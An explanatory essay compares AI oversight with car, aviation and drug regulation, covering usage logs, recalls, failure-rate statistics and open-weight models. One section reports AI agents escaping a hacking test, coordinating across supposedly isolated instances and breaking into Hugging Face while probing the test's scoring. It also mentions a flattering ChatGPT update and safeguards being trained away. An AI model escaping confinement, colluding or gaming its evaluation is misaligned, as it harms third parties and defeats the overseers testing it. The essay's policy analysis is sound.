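The public benefits from such records only if the company is honest about them. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi ran her over, failed to detect that she was underneath, and dragged her 20 feet while pulling over. According to *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* in Issues in Science and Technology, Cruise left the dragging out of its crash report. Cruise lost its operating permit and its chief executive,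 and General Motors eventually closed it.

Outsiders who want to study AI use depend on the developer in much the same way. In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic chose a sampling period that included the release of a new Claude model, so that METR could compare how people used Claude Code before and after. A safety regulator would want this kind of evidence. But Anthropic also paid for the analysis and left out business customers, and METR's sample included only people who had let the company use their data to improve its models.

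*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes a tension between access and independence, because the organisation with the best records often has the most to gain from a favourable result. The paper recommends that companies disclose their definitions and methods, and that outsiders get controlled access to repeat the analysis. It doesn't recommend excluding companies, since nobody else could do some of the work. Some users would object to even carefully controlled access, because a conversation about debt is much more personal than a record of a car's speed and braking.

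### Faults and repairs that reach everyone

A defective car part spreads only as quickly as the company sells cars, but a fault in a hosted model can reach every user within a day because they all use the same model. The company can repair the model just as fast, and users don't have to take anything to a dealer, as they might with a recalled car. For example, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users and began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

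The expected number of harmful conversations before a repair is

H = r × n × t

where r is the share of conversations in which the fault causes harm, n is the number of conversations a day and t is the number of days until the repair. If r is one in 100,000, n is 10 million and t is 4, then H is 400.

A developer can reduce H by releasing a model gradually. If only 1% of users have it for the first four days, the expected number of harmful conversations falls to 4. The chance of at least one is still 1 − e⁻⁴, or about 98%, so the developer has a good chance of seeing the fault with a hundredth as many harmful conversations. But someone must recognise the fault, and OpenAI missed its model's flattery in a trial of this kind. Carmakers could not have found Takata's defect by selling a few cars first, because the airbags took years to deteriorate. Harm that builds up slowly in a chatbot's users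 would also be missed in a four-day trial.

Repairing a model can be less certain than repairing a car. Retraining a model to fix one behaviour may change others, so the developer has to test it again, whereas a new ignition switch has no effect on the brakes. A model can also become less reliable without any change to its software. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated where the rear was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. IEEE Spectrum uses the crash to explain model drift, in which the world comes to differ from a model's training data. A fleet that moves to a city with different buses may start making such mistakes.

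### Models that nobody can recall

None of these advantages applies to private copies of an open-weight model, which send the developer no logs. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can publish a corrected version, but a criminal who benefits from the fault has good reason to keep using the old one.

A car recall works because manufacturers can contact owners, most of whom want safe cars. An open-weight model is harder to recall because anyone can copy it for free and modify it at home, and there is no record of who has a copy.

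Anthropic concludes from this that pre-deployment testing matters more for open-weight models, and that testers should examine whether the safeguards survive an attempt to train them away. A company that finds serious misuse of a hosted model can add classifiers or require customers to identify themselves. A company that wants to publish the parameters of an equally capable model has to make it resist misuse before release and stop people from removing that resistance with further training.

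Anthropic sells access to closed models and admits that it is "not an impartial actor". In 2024 it thought that the vast majority of AI systems, and perhaps all of them, were safe to publish. It also acknowledged that openness lets more people find weaknesses. A business that offers an open-weight model to its own customers can monitor their use, much as a taxi company can inspect cars that it didn't build. The main gap in monitoring is the use of models that people run privately.

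### Harm without a reliable rate

In 1966, five people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, compared with 1.1 in 2025, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Nobody can calculate such a rate for chatbots, because nobody knows how many people have been harmed or how much people use chatbots.

A fatal crash leaves a wrecked car and a police report, but someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may become ill weeks later and not mention the chatbot to a doctor. Even when the advice clearly played a part, people can disagree about how much it contributed.

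The total number of conversations could serve as the denominator for a failure rate, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose two chatbots each have 10 million conversations and each give 50 dangerous answers to people considering suicide. The first has 20,000 conversations about suicide and the second has 200,000. Both fail five times per million conversations, but the first fails in 0.25% of its conversations about suicide and the second in 0.025%. If the public saw only the totals, a company with many vulnerable users could look worse than a more dangerous competitor.

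A milder version of this problem already causes confusion with cars. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* examines California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated cars recorded how far the cars drove and how often the automation was switched off or overridden. A company that tested on empty suburban roads could report fewer disengagements than one that tested downtown, even if its technology was worse. California's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as a way to compare companies.

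The paper distinguishes several ways such figures can mislead. The event counted may not measure what people care about, as when they treat disengagements as a measure of safety. The figures may omit exposure or come from different conditions. Companies may also differ in what they notice and record, so an AI developer that monitors its users closely could report more incidents than one that hardly monitors them.

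Knowing the exposure helps, but fatal accidents can still be too rare to compare. The paper cites a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers. At the national death rate, human drivers would have about 0.08 fatal accidents over that distance, so the study had to compare less severe crashes. Waymo has since published results for more than 70 million miles and claims to be 70% to 90% safer than human drivers on measures such as injuries and airbag deployments.

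Deaths are still too rare to support such a claim. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles with two deaths, or one per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.12 to 3.6 per 100 million miles. The national rate of 1.1 is well within that range, and it includes driving on roads and in weather that Waymo's cars may not encounter.

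*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* advises companies and regulators to decide before deployment what they will want to know. For a chatbot, that could mean counting conversations about suicide as well as dangerous answers to them. The paper argues about method and reports no measurements, and it leaves open how well its advice applies beyond cars. But following the advice would take a developer little work, since clustering tools already count conversations by subject.

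### The test that left the test hall

A dangerous car can be crash-tested without harming anyone because it stays inside the test hall, but AI agents can get out of their tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. METR, which examined the agents' records, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

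*A Well Traveled Path Forward for AI Products* points out that OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test. The break-in is therefore a warning of what could happen, but it doesn't prove that a public product is beyond control. Testers often have to reduce safeguards to find out what a model can do, though, so the most informative tests may also be the most dangerous.

The break-in is also a problem for people who prefer to compare AI with drugs. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that laboratories should keep developing more powerful models, as drug companies do with new compounds, provided that a barrier separates experiments from public use. But unlike a drug compound, which can't leave a locked cabinet by itself, an agent that can find weaknesses in computer systems may escape before it reaches the barrier.

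Tests of dangerous agents are more like trials of automated cars on public roads than like indoor crash tests. Everyone involved accepts that road trials can hurt outsiders, so California requires companies to hold a permit and report on their testing. A similar rule for dangerous agents could require a company to show how it confines them during tests, keep complete logs and report any escape. SB 53 does nearly the reverse by exempting such tests.

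### Robotaxis, aircraft and drugs

Robotaxis resemble AI models in several ways that ordinary cars do not. They record what they do, their makers can change the software remotely, and they fail in ways that nobody predicted. IEEE Spectrum argues that they also work on the same statistical principles as language models. It adds that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you, but that difference has shrunk now that models write and run software.

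Unlike a general-purpose AI model, a robotaxi has one job. It usually works in a few cities, its owner can take the whole fleet off the road, and its passengers have little reason to make it crash. Robotaxis are therefore a good guide to what a company can learn from logs, and to how much a regulator misses without them, but a poor guide to misuse.

Robotaxi accidents also show how little companies learn from each other. Eight months after the Cruise accident, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier along, scraping five parked vehicles. Both cars had moved after a collision when they should have stopped. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that NHTSA's power to order recalls suits identical parts, such as the ignition switch in every Chevrolet Cobalt. It doesn't let the agency tell all robotaxi companies to check for the same dangerous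 behaviour.

When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) identifies an unsafe condition, it can order every affected operator to show that it has fixed the problem, and let each decide how. In 2009 an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots held the plane in a stall. Airbus replaced the sensors on two types of aircraft, other manufacturers tested theirs, and airlines around the world had to give pilots extra training.

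A similar order would suit a fault that several AI models share. If one company discovered that a certain trick made its model explain how to build a weapon, a regulator could give the others a week to test theirs. This would be easier to organise because there are few leading developers. But the regulator would have to keep the trick secret until the companies had blocked it, because publishing it would help people misuse the models. Aviation authorities can publish their findings about icy sensors without making the fault more likely to occur.

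Aviation is also a better guide than cars to how much risk people will accept. Research from the 1960s and 1980s found that people accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater when they choose them than when others impose them. Someone who asks a chatbot for investment advice chooses a risk, as a driver does, but someone who loses money to a fraudster using the same chatbot does not, and neither did Hugging Face. A developer could therefore meet its customers' expectations and still expose other people to more danger than they would accept.

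Drugs are a better comparison than cars when the harm would be irreversible, because the FDA can stop a product before the public uses it. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, contrasts the FDA's rules for clinical trials with AI companies' private testing. But a drug's use is about as predictable as a car's, so drug regulation is a better guide to the powers a regulator needs than to what the tests should contain.

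Such powers cost money, whichever industry's rules governments copy. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimates that an established safety regulator typically needs more than £100 million a year, and that an AI regulator might need more. NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

Amodei doubts that any of these industries will be a good comparison for long. He thinks the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble nuclear material usable in weapons, and that governments would then need stricter measures than he now proposes. In that case, monitoring usage would play a much smaller part, because governments control nuclear material mainly by deciding who may have it.
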